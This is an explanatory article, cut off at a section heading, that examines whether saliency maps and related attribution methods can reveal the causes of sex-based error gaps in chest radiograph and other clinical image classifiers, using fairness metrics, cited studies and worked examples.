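# Whether saliency maps can be used to audit clinical classifiers for subgroup bias

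## What saliency maps and subgroup audits are

A saliency map is a heat map that shows how strongly each part of an input influenced a classifier's output. On a chest radiograph, warm colours usually mark strong influence and cold colours mark weak influence. Researchers also call it an attribution map, or a post-hoc explanation because software computes it after training without changing the classifier. A subgroup audit compares how well a classifier performs in different groups of patients, such as women and men. Some researchers propose combining the two. They suggest that if a classifier errs more often in women, comparing its maps for female and male patients might show that it uses different evidence for each sex, and might explain the errors.

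Suppose an auditor tests a pneumonia classifier on 1,000 chest radiographs, 500 from each sex, with pneumonia present in half of each group. The classifier raises false alarms for 73 of the 250 women without pneumonia and 55 of the 250 men without it. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) reported these counts for one such network. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan, course of antibiotics or hospital admission. The auditor now wants to know why women get more false alarms, because each possible cause would need a different fix. The network may confuse breast tissue with the haze of an infected lung. Its training data may have included too few women, the women in this dataset may have been imaged on different machines, or the cut-off between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" may work better for men.

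### From a radiograph to a decision

To a computer, a radiograph is a grid of brightness values. Call the whole grid $x$ and a single pixel $x_i$. Many classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the grid. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a mottled texture, appears at each place. Later layers filter the feature maps of earlier ones, so the patterns grow more complex and the grids coarser. The last layers condense everything into one number, the logit $S(x)$, and a squashing function turns the logit into a score between 0 and 1:

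$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-S(x)}}$$

During training, an algorithm adjusts the filter weights until labelled images with pneumonia score high and the others score low. The labels usually apply to whole images and don't mark where the disease is, so using any pattern that correlates with the label in the training data reduces the training error, even if the pattern isn't a sign of disease. Researchers call such patterns shortcuts. For example, a chest drain predicts a collapsed lung because doctors insert drains to treat one.

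To get from a score to a decision, the developers choose a threshold $t$, and the classifier calls an image positive when $p(x) \ge t$. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier calls positive. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the disease whom it calls positive, and specificity is one minus that. With TP, FN, FP and TN for the counts of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives:

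$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

In the pneumonia case the sums are short.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia, called positive | 200 of 250 | 205 of 250 |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Without pneumonia, called positive | 73 of 250 | 55 of 250 |
| False-positive rate | 29.2% | 22.0% |

The gap in FPR is 7.2 percentage points, and the gap in sensitivity is 2. Both estimates are very uncertain at this sample size. The 95% interval for the FPR gap runs from roughly half a point to over 14 points, and the interval for the sensitivity gap includes zero.

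Both rates change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose four men without pneumonia score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four men with it score 0.35, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Of the 16 pairs, 15 are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. If eight women have the same scores plus 0.15, their AUROC is also 0.94. But if the classifier flags everyone who scores 0.5 or higher, it misses one of the four men with pneumonia and raises no false alarms among the other men, while it misses none of the women with pneumonia and raises a false alarm for one of the four women without it.

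A higher threshold for women (0.65) would give the two groups the same error rates. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is built on the distinction between differences in ranking and differences in error rates. If the classifier ranks one group's images less well, that group needs a better model, but if only the error rates differ, the developers can adjust the threshold without retraining.

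Calibration is about whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 70% of the patients who score near 0.7 have the disease. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts the $n$ patients into bins by score and averages the distance between the mean score $\bar{p}_b$ and the observed disease frequency $o_b$ in each bin of $n_b$ patients:

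$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|o_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) points out that this calibration measure looks worse in small samples even when the classifier is equally good. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives a score of 0.5 to ten women and to a thousand men. By chance, the share who are ill will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average among the women, and by little more than one among the men. An audit that compares a small group with a large one can therefore report a calibration gap that the classifier did not cause.

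Fairness researchers have turned these measures into formal criteria. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, list the common ones. Write $Y$ for the true state of the patient (1 for ill), $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's decision and $A$ for the patient's sex. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{female}) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{male})$$

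Equalised odds adds the same condition for $Y=0$, i.e. equal false-positive rates. Accuracy parity requires the same share of correct decisions in each group. Demographic parity requires the classifier to call the same share of each group ill, whatever their true state, which makes little sense if the disease is more common in one sex.

These criteria can conflict. In a toy example by Xu and colleagues, a classifier calls half the men and half the women ill, so it satisfies demographic parity, but it is right about six men in ten and only three women in ten. When prevalence differs between groups, equalised odds generally conflicts with calibration in every group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found this conflict in practice. Among their models for the label "no finding", those with smaller error gaps between the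 sexes tended to have larger calibration gaps (correlation −0.73). A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the classifier calls healthy, so a higher FPR means more missed disease, whereas in the pneumonia case it means more false alarms.

### How the maps are made

Saliency methods take a trained network and one image and give each pixel or region a number for its influence on the network's output. The methods differ in how influence is defined.

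The simplest map is the input gradient:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

In words, it is how fast the logit would change if pixel $i$ became slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed the same. One backward pass through the network gives the value for all pixels at once. The result is often speckled, because the gradient can jump between neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the image $N$ times and averaging the gradients:

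$$M_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial S(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Gradients have a deeper weakness, which noise does not reliably cure. They describe only very small changes. Imagine a "network" with a single input and the output $S(x)=\min(x,1)$. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if the input had been absent. Integrated Gradients addresses this by choosing a baseline image $x'$, often all black, and adding up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the real image:

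$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + a\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the toy case, with a baseline of 0, this gives the correct value, 1. In general, the values of all pixels add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, the logit for the image minus the logit for the baseline. The map therefore depends on the baseline. The factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ is zero wherever a pixel matches the baseline, so with a black baseline the darkest parts of a radiograph get almost no attribution. These parts include air, and air in the wrong place is the sign of a collapsed lung.

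Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on the network's last feature maps instead of on pixels. It grew out of an older method, the class activation map, which *CheXNet* (2017), an early pneumonia classifier, used to show where it found evidence of disease. That network averages each of its final feature maps $f_k$ and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. To draw the map for a disease, its developers applied the same weights $w_k$ to the feature maps before averaging:

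$$M = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other final layers. It computes a weight for each feature map from the gradient of the logit, averaged over the $Z$ cells $(u,v)$ of the grid, and keeps only the positive part of the sum:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial f_k(u,v)}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k f_k\Big)$$

For a network built like CheXNet, $\alpha_k$ is just $w_k/Z$, and the two methods yield the same picture apart from the negative regions.

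The last feature maps are small. In DenseNet-121, a standard network for chest radiographs, they are 7 by 7 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. On a film about 40 cm wide, each cell covers nearly 6 cm. Software then stretches this grid to the size of the image and interpolates between the cells. The resulting smooth blobs, common in published figures, look more precise than they are. A Grad-CAM map can distinguish the upper left of the chest from the lower right, but it can't easily distinguish a lung from the breast tissue in front of it or the ribs beside it.

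Occlusion needs no gradients. Software covers a region $R$ of the image with a uniform patch $g$, runs the network again and records the drop in the logit:

$$O_R = S(x) - S(x_{R \to g})$$

Occlusion covers a patch of the image with a grey square, measures how much the classifier's score drops, and repeats this across the whole image. Of the five methods, it is the closest to an experiment, because it changes the input and measures the effect. But a radiograph with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so part of the drop may be caused by the square itself.

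Most software rescales each map for display so that its largest value is 1. This removes the absolute size of the influence, so a map for a patient whose score barely depends on the image can look as vivid as any other.

Clinical classifiers also work on tables of laboratory values, ages and diagnoses. SHAP and LIME are the common methods for explaining their predictions. SHAP divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the variables. Each variable's share is the change it makes to the prediction when it is introduced, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could be introduced. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

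### Gap, encoding and reliance

Studies of bias in medical imaging report three kinds of finding that are easy to confuse. A performance gap is a difference between groups in a measure such as AUROC or FPR. Encoding means that someone could predict the patient's sex from the model's internal features, whether or not the model uses that information. Reliance is how much the model's output would change if a given feature of the image, such as the breast shadow, changed and everything else stayed the same. A network can have a performance gap without relying on anything outside the lungs. For example, it can produce more false positives in women because breast tissue makes their lungs harder to read.

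Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, deliberately produced performance gaps between the sexes. They trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise 14 diseases in a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some training sets held only men, some only women and some a mixture, always with the same number of cases of each disease per sex. The team repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. Networks trained on men did worse on women than networks trained on women, and vice versa. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, the average AUROC for that sex was already significantly lower than with an even mixture. An even mixture did about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset and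 with two other network designs. Because the researchers controlled the sex composition of the training data and kept the disease counts equal, composition is the likely cause of the drop. They attributed it to structural differences between male and female images, but the experiment does not show which structures are responsible.

Later work has narrowed this lesson. The review by Xu and colleagues cites a contrasting study of Alzheimer's diagnosis from brain scans, in which the model did not perform significantly worse for the under-represented sex. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) offers the explanation that balance is crucial in some cases and irrelevant in others, and that one can predict which from how well the groups separate in the model's internal features. It supports this with a proof under certain assumptions and experiments on several datasets.

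In the broadest recent count, Lotfinia and colleagues compared the sexes in up to 117 chest radiograph models on each of five datasets. In four of the datasets, no model had a significant sex difference in AUROC. In the fifth, from Spain, 8 of 54 models did, and seven of those eight detect an enlarged heart and ranked women's images more accurately. Differences in FPR at the shared threshold were far more common: 93 of 117 models in one US hospital, 55 of 117 in another, and 46 of 54 in the Spanish data, but none of 54 in the NIH data. These findings do not refute the 2020 result, because the newer models learned from pooled images of both sexes, without the extreme imbalance that Larrazabal and colleagues created, and because a test that finds no significant difference can miss a small one. They do suggest that an auditor who finds unequal FPRs should check the threshold early.

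The central study on encoding is by Yang and colleagues, who trained 3,456 networks on radiographs from a Boston hospital to recognise four labels. They then froze each network's feature extractor and fitted a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict age, race or sex from the features. The features contained a good deal of information about all three traits. Networks that encoded a trait more strongly also tended to have larger error gaps between the groups. The correlation was 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung, and 0.82 for age and "no finding".

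Yang and colleagues conclude that the models use demographic shortcuts, though they add that a model may encode a trait without using it. The correlation between encoding and fairness gaps is not enough to show shortcut use, because the networks differed in their training settings, and a setting could plausibly increase both. The debiasing results are stronger evidence. Some training methods that penalise the use of group information closed gaps, for example between age groups, with little loss in overall AUROC, as long as the test images came from the same source as the training images. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* had already introduced a more deliberate test of the link, in which researchers strengthen or weaken the encoding during training and check whether the fairness measures change with it.

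Strong encoding of sex is close to the norm in image encoders. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00 for predicting sex from the features of three image encoders. The encoder that scored 0.98 had learned from ordinary photographs and had no medical training. If sex can be predicted from the features of nearly every encoder, then being able to predict it from a particular classifier's features is weak evidence that the classifier is biased.

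Researchers have tried removing such information from a model's features and measuring how much its predictions worsen. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, took the frozen features of six models, subtracted the part from which a linear formula can predict sex, and retrained the disease classifiers on the remainder. Sex was the most strongly encoded of 24 patient characteristics (AUROC 0.942), yet removing it lowered the AUROC for ten findings by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was less strongly encoded (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.018. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together made predictions worse but did not narrow the gaps between the sexes. However, the method removed only linearly encoded information, and a small neural network could still recover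 sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, reports a less reassuring result for one finding, an enlarged heart. Erasing sex and age together lowered the AUROC for this finding in all three chest radiograph models tested. Sharma then paired each patient who had the condition with a healthy patient of similar age, so that age no longer predicted the diagnosis, and repeated the erasure. AUROC still fell by 0.002 to 0.008 more than the chance level. This extra drop disappeared when the pairs were also matched on sex, which suggests that the classifiers had gained accuracy by using the correlation between sex and the condition in these data as a shortcut. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because an effect of a few thousandths in one finding can vanish in an average over ten, and the patients came from different hospitals.

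Erasure gives better evidence of reliance than error counts do, but it doesn't fully answer the auditor's question. It requires access to the model's internal features, and it measures how a retrained classifier performs without them, which differs somewhat from how the deployed one behaves. It also removes "sex" as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular woman's pneumonia score rose because of her breast tissue, the shape of her rib cage or something at the edge of the film. A saliency map at least marks a place in her image. The question is whether comparing such maps between women and men can provide evidence of reliance, which neither error rates nor encoding tests provide.

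## What a difference between maps would have to show

Take the pneumonia classifier again, which raised 18 more false alarms among women than among men. Suppose the auditor averages its maps for each sex and finds that the women's maps are warmer over the lower chest, where the breast shadow lies. The obvious reading is that the network mistakes breast tissue for pneumonia, and that this produces the extra false alarms. For that to follow, five things have to be true:

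1. The maps are faithful, i.e. they mark the pixels that the network in fact uses.
2. They are equally faithful for women and for men.
3. The difference does not come from anatomy or from case mix, the kinds of disease and image found in each group.
4. The network takes a sex-linked cue from the region, and not a sign of disease.
5. That cue causes the extra errors.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

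### Whether a map reveals what the network uses

Faithfulness concerns what would happen if the image changed. If the breast shadow were fainter, would the pneumonia score fall? Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods cannot answer such questions in general. Two properties define the family. A method is complete if the attributions $\Phi_j$ of all features add up to the output for this image minus the average output over a set of baseline images $\mu$:

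$$\sum_j \Phi_j(x) = S(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,S(X)$$

A method is linear if, whenever the model is just a sum of separate functions $S_j(x_j)$ of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For a model of this additive kind, the two together fix the attribution:

$$\Phi_j(x) = S_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,S_j(X_j)$$

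So the attribution depends on the function's value for this patient and on its average over the baseline. It doesn't depend on how the function behaves close to the patient, which is what the auditor wants to know.

Suppose the only feature is the brightness of the breast shadow, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with a value of 0.6 for this patient and a black baseline. One network ignores the shadow, so $S(x)=0$ everywhere. Another computes $S(x)=|x-0.3|/0.3-1$, which is 0 at both the baseline and 0.6. The shadow's attribution is therefore zero for both networks. But if the shadow brightens from 0.6 to 0.7, the second network's logit rises by a third while the first one's stays at 0. Conversely, the input to the earlier toy network $\min(x,1)$ gets an attribution of 1 at $x=2$, although small changes there have no effect on the output.

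The main theorem treats the auditor's task as a test between two hypotheses, for example "the output does not respond to this feature near this patient" and "it does". The auditor may use any rule, but only the attribution goes into it. Sensitivity and specificity are those for the least favourable model on each side. The theorem needs the baseline to lie partly outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also needs a class of models rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the patient with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, and ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Then, for every complete and linear method,

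$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing does equally well, since answering "it does" at random 30% of the time, without looking at the map, gives a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. A corollary applies the result to spurious features, such as a watermark on a radiograph, and a more general version covers groups of pixels.

This is a worst-case result. An Integrated Gradients map may still be right, but the map alone cannot justify a conclusion about the network's behaviour. Trained networks might behave better than the counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted which changes mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad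 and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests changed single pixels in small pictures such as handwritten digits, whereas an auditor cares about whole regions of a radiograph, so the results may not apply to clinical audits.

The theorem leaves several things open. Grad-CAM and occlusion are not complete in this sense, so it doesn't cover them, which is not evidence that they do better. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. And the auditor can always skip the map and query the network. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the auditor wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\delta$. A test that tries $n$ random values of one feature never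 raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries already give 92%. The same task takes about 20,000 queries for ten pixels at once, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An auditor can't try every possible change to a breast shadow, but can pick one meaningful change, such as fading it, and measure the effect.

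Later theory is hardly more encouraging about gradients. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label other, randomly drawn cases. A gradient is not informative in this sense if the user knows only that the model is a differentiable function. It becomes informative if the user also knows a low enough limit on how steep and how curved the function is. Similarly, SHAP is informative for decision trees only if the trees are shallow. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more maps does not solve the problem by itself. The proofs concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work.

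Researchers can still test a particular set of maps against a particular network. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, did this for mammography classifiers by replacing between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. If a map is faithful, replacing its most salient pixels should lower the score more than replacing its least salient ones, and it did in 94% to 99% of the images. This does not contradict the theorems, because the test queries the network again instead of relying on the map alone. The check is coarse, though, because a map can pass it and still be wrong about the region the auditor is asking about.

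Maps also vary between networks that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?*, a study of electrocardiogram classifiers, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of networks that differed only in their random training seed. The study attributes this to training runs that settle on different but equally valid internal solutions. If so, each map may be faithful to its own network, but a sex difference found in one network's maps would be a finding about that network and might disappear after retraining on the same data.

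### Comparing like with like

Even if the maps are reasonably faithful on average, they may be less faithful for one sex. Evidence that this happens comes mostly from tabular data. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods that imitate a classifier with a simpler model, using four datasets, including one on deaths in intensive care. The rate at which the simpler model agreed with the classifier differed by up to 7% between groups, and was up to 21% below the average for the worst-served group. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) compared six methods on three datasets and found such disparities more likely with some methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

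Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a simple identity about what unequal errors do to an audit. Here "gap" means the difference between two groups in the average prediction:

$$\text{gap in the explanation} = \text{gap in the classifier} + \text{difference in the explanation's mean error}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 30% of women and 30% of men high-risk, and the imitation model used to explain it gives the right rate for men but a rate 5 percentage points too high for women. An auditor who looks only at the imitation model will find a 5-point gap that the classifier does not have. Errors in the opposite direction can hide a real gap. This arithmetic applies to imitation models and not to heat maps of pixels, but a difference between groups in heat maps can also come from the explanation method.

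The evidence is thinner for images. In Jaheen's deletion test, Grad-CAM and occlusion maps were somewhat less faithful in dense breasts than in others before adjustment, but none of the differences was significant after adjustment for case mix and the number of tests. An audit by sex would need to run the same test separately for women and men.

Anatomy can make maps differ between groups even when the network works the same way for both. Suppose the breast shadow covers 30% of the lung fields in women and 10% in men. A uniform map, which carries no information, would then place three times as much of its saliency on the shadow in women as in men. Any comparison of regions therefore needs a chance level for each image, based on the region's size and position.

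Case mix is harder to deal with. In the cancers Jaheen studied, calcifications (clusters of tiny specks) made up 58.7% of the lesions in dense breasts and 31.8% of those in other breasts. Dense breasts were also smaller. Maps mark calcifications less accurately than solid lumps, and case mix explained about half or more of each unadjusted gap in map accuracy. Jaheen could find this out because radiologists had outlined every lesion. Without outlines, an auditor who sees that two groups' maps differ cannot tell whether one group's maps are worse or its disease is in a different place.

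The same caution applies to *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of bias in chest radiograph classifiers. It checks whether the SHAP values of a network's internal features point in the same or opposite directions in different subgroups, and interprets differences in how the network represents subgroups as a sign of learned bias. But 18.3% of the Black patients in its data had an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of the White patients, so features that respond to heart size should differ between the two groups even without learned bias.

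One way to avoid confounding by anatomy and case mix is to compare different networks on the same patients. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train two extra networks, one for the same disease on data balanced by sex and one that predicts sex. They divide the images into regions and rank the regions by average saliency for each network. Then they check whether the audited network's ranking departs from the balanced network's in the direction of the sex predictor's. All three networks process the same images, so a difference in heart size between women and men cannot by itself produce the result. The method requires suitable training data and images aligned well enough that each region covers the same anatomy in every patient. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still correlational.

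### Where, but not what

Even if the auditor has dealt with all of this and the network does use the lower chest more in women, the map doesn't show whether the network is using signs of pneumonia or an unrelated cue. Both can appear in the lower chest, and the map marks only the location.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates this with bird species. The heat usually falls on the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps look almost identical, and a viewer can only guess whether colour, texture or shape determined the classification. *Signal or noise?* points out that heat on the T-wave of an electrocardiogram (the bump that follows each heartbeat's main spike) could refer to its height, its shape or the time since the beat began. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026), an audit of celebrity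 photographs, has the same limit. It averaged the maps of a network that predicts the label "attractive" over the 64 highest-scoring images in each group. The heat lay on the centre of the face for young women and mostly on the upper forehead for older men. The network also ranked older men's images much less well. The study states that the maps neither identify the properties used in each region nor explain the gap in performance.

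Some shortcuts are easy to recognise on a saliency map. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget et al. (2024) found that the maps of a network that detects enlarged hearts highlighted pacemakers, although the network also used the heart itself. A pacemaker is easy to recognise because it has an outline and a clinical meaning. Sourget et al. contrast it with shortcuts such as image noise, which are much harder to spot.

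Brightness, texture and blur can be worse still, because they may cover the very area where a doctor would look, and blur is one of the shortcuts that experimenters have planted on purpose. Imagine a network that computes nothing but the average brightness of the lungs:

$$S(x) = 10 \times (\text{mean lung brightness}) - 5$$

The classifier labels a patient ill if $S(x)$ is at least 0. Its gradient map is equally warm over both lungs and cold everywhere else, as we would expect for a pneumonia detector. But breast tissue in front of the lungs makes them look brighter. If patients without pneumonia have an average brightness of 0.46 among women and 0.40 among men, their average logits are −0.4 and −1.0. With a similar spread in both groups, a larger share of these women than men are wrongly labeled ill. The map highlights only the lungs, so it doesn't show that breast tissue causes the difference.

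Achara and colleagues suspect something similar in their chest radiographs. When they weakened the link between sex and disease in the training data, the regional pattern changed in a way that suggested a diffuse cue rather than a local one. They propose shadowing from breast tissue as a possible source, but warn that this is a human explanation and may not match what the network does.

Heat on a sex-linked region can even be a sign that the network is doing the right thing. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being related to the disease themselves. Their simplest example translates easily to radiographs. Let the brightness over the lung be disease plus overlying breast tissue, $D+T$, and let a spot beside the lung show the tissue alone, $T$. The best formula subtracts one from the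 other:

$$S = (D+T) - T = D$$

The output does not depend on breast tissue. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the lung and the spot +2 and −2 for a healthy woman with $T=2$, and +0.5 and −0.5 for a healthy man with $T=0.5$. Both patients score 0, but their attributions differ fourfold because the network has corrected for breast tissue. A deletion test won't expose the misreading, since covering the spot would change the score and the map would count as faithful. Haufe and colleagues conclude that high importance on a protected attribute need not mean that the model uses it for prediction, and they list gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME among the methods with this problem.

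Changing the image gives more direct evidence. In a separate test, Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the score with the drop from filling in patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. This measures reliance on the lesion and doesn't require a map. An auditor could do the same with the breast shadow, though the result would depend on how realistic the altered image looks.

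### From a cue to an error

A model can rely on a shortcut that does not explain its errors. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps by image segment, and on one dataset this revealed reliance on a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy. Such reliance may cause problems at another hospital where the shortcut no longer predicts the disease, but it would not account for 18 extra false alarms at this one.

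The errors may also have a cause that no map displays. For example, Lotfinia and colleagues trace many gaps in false-positive rates to a shared decision threshold. A map explains the score of one image, but it does not show whether the threshold suits women as well as men.

Nor is it automatically wrong for a network to use different evidence for each sex. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) writes the probability of disease $y$ given an image $x$ as a mixture over groups $a$:

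$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\,p(a \mid x)$$

If the image reveals the patient's sex clearly, the term $p(a \mid x)$ is close to 1 for one sex, and the network can learn a separate rule for each. Images vary a good deal in how clearly they reveal group membership. In eleven combinations of dataset and trait, the AUROC for predicting the trait ranged from 0.642 to 0.986. Separate rules may reflect real differences in how a disease looks, and then forcing the network to use a single rule would hurt patients. They may also let the network learn a bad rule for one sex. To find out which, the auditor has to change the suspected cue and count the errors again, separately for women and men.

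### When the maps look the same

An auditor who finds no difference between the maps for women and men may want to report that the network treats both groups alike. That conclusion follows only if the maps show every difference in what the network uses, if highlighting the same place means the network is using the same cue, and if using the same cue leads to equal errors.

A classifier can produce the same maps for two groups and still make more errors in one of them. The lung-brightness network is an extreme case, because its gradient map is identical for every patient while its false alarms vary. Maps can also miss differences because Grad-CAM's cells are coarse or because the maps are rescaled for display. Even a shortcut that the network uses for both groups can harm one more than the other. If a network detects collapsed lungs mainly by the chest drain, its maps will look alike for women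 and men who have drains, but it will miss more of the women if doctors give women drains less often.

Differences between groups can also cancel out inside the network. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, derive how this works for networks whose last layer is linear. Write $z_k$ for the network's final internal features, $w_k$ for their weights and $b$ for a constant. The logit is

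$$S(x) = b + \sum_k w_k z_k = b + \sum_k \phi_k(x), \qquad \phi_k(x) = w_k z_k$$

so $\phi_k$ is the contribution of feature $k$. Now take all patients with the same true state $y$, for instance everyone without pneumonia. For each feature, subtract the average contribution among these patients from the average among the women alone, and call the result $\Delta_k$. Do the same for the logit and call it $\Delta^{\text{out}}$. The constant $b$ drops out, and because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

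$$\Delta^{\text{out}} = \sum_k \Delta_k \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad |\Delta^{\text{out}}| \le \sum_k |\Delta_k|$$

The gap in the score equals the signed sum of the gaps in the contributions. The right-hand side of the inequality is the attribution disparity, which counts every difference whatever its sign. The cancellation ratio is the share of it that disappears in the sum:

$$C = 1 - \frac{|\Delta^{\text{out}}|}{\sum_k |\Delta_k|}$$

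Suppose one feature contributes 0.8 more for women than for patients overall, and another contributes 0.7 less. The score gap is only 0.1, so an audit of average scores would find almost nothing. But the attribution disparity is 1.5, and the cancellation ratio is $1-0.1/1.5$, or about 0.93.

These contributions belong to internal features, not pixels. In a network like CheXNet, however, they are directly linked to the class activation map, because each $z_k$ is the average of one of the feature maps that make it up. If the two features in the example are active in the same part of the chest, their differences cancel in the map as they do in the score, and the averaged maps for women and men will look nearly the same.

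Özbulak and colleagues then asked whether penalising attribution disparity during training makes classifiers fairer. They used skin-lesion images, with sex as the group, and retinal images for glaucoma, with race as the group. The team trained networks with each of three existing penalties, which push the groups' scores or error rates together, both alone and with the attribution penalty added. There were 960 models across all settings, cross-validation folds and random seeds. The models were compared on the trade-off between balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) and the equalised odds difference, which measures how far the groups' error rates diverge. The hypervolume summarises the best trade-offs that a family of models attains, and higher is better.

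| Data | Penalty on outputs | Gain in hypervolume from adding the attribution penalty | Equalised odds difference, without → with (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | MeanEodd | 7.02% | 5.52 → 4.20 |
| Skin lesions, sex | Fairret | 1.49% | 5.90 → 3.79 |
| Skin lesions, sex | DiffEodd | 10.57% | 5.99 → 3.67 |
| Glaucoma, race | MeanEodd | 4.14% | 8.30 → 6.09 |
| Glaucoma, race | Fairret | 2.24% | 8.34 → 7.17 |
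| Glaucoma, race | DiffEodd | 2.58% | 7.20 → 6.55 |

The 95% intervals for all six hypervolume gains lie above zero, some barely. The last column compares the fairest models whose balanced accuracy stayed close to that of networks trained without any penalty. In these comparisons, adding the attribution penalty changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while attribution disparity fell by 42.5% to 82.0% and the cancellation ratio fell every time.

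The true gains may be smaller than they look. Each output penalty alone had five settings, whereas each combination had 25. The best of 25 attempts tends to beat the best of five even if the added penalty does nothing. The team also picked the models in the last column by their results on the test data.

A high cancellation ratio doesn't prove bias either. The network that subtracts breast tissue treats both sexes correctly, yet its ratio is 1 if the last layer does the subtraction. Özbulak and colleagues therefore use the ratio as a diagnostic, not as a criterion of fairness. An auditor can use it to detect differences that aren't visible in the scores, but needs access to the network's last layer to compute it, and still has to find out what the features respond to in the image.

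## Studies that compare maps between patient groups

Few researchers have compared maps between groups of real patients, and fewer still have done so for a network that diagnoses a disease. Haupt and colleagues, whose network produced the 73 and 55 false alarms in the pneumonia example, made the most direct comparison of women and men.

### Pneumonia in women and men

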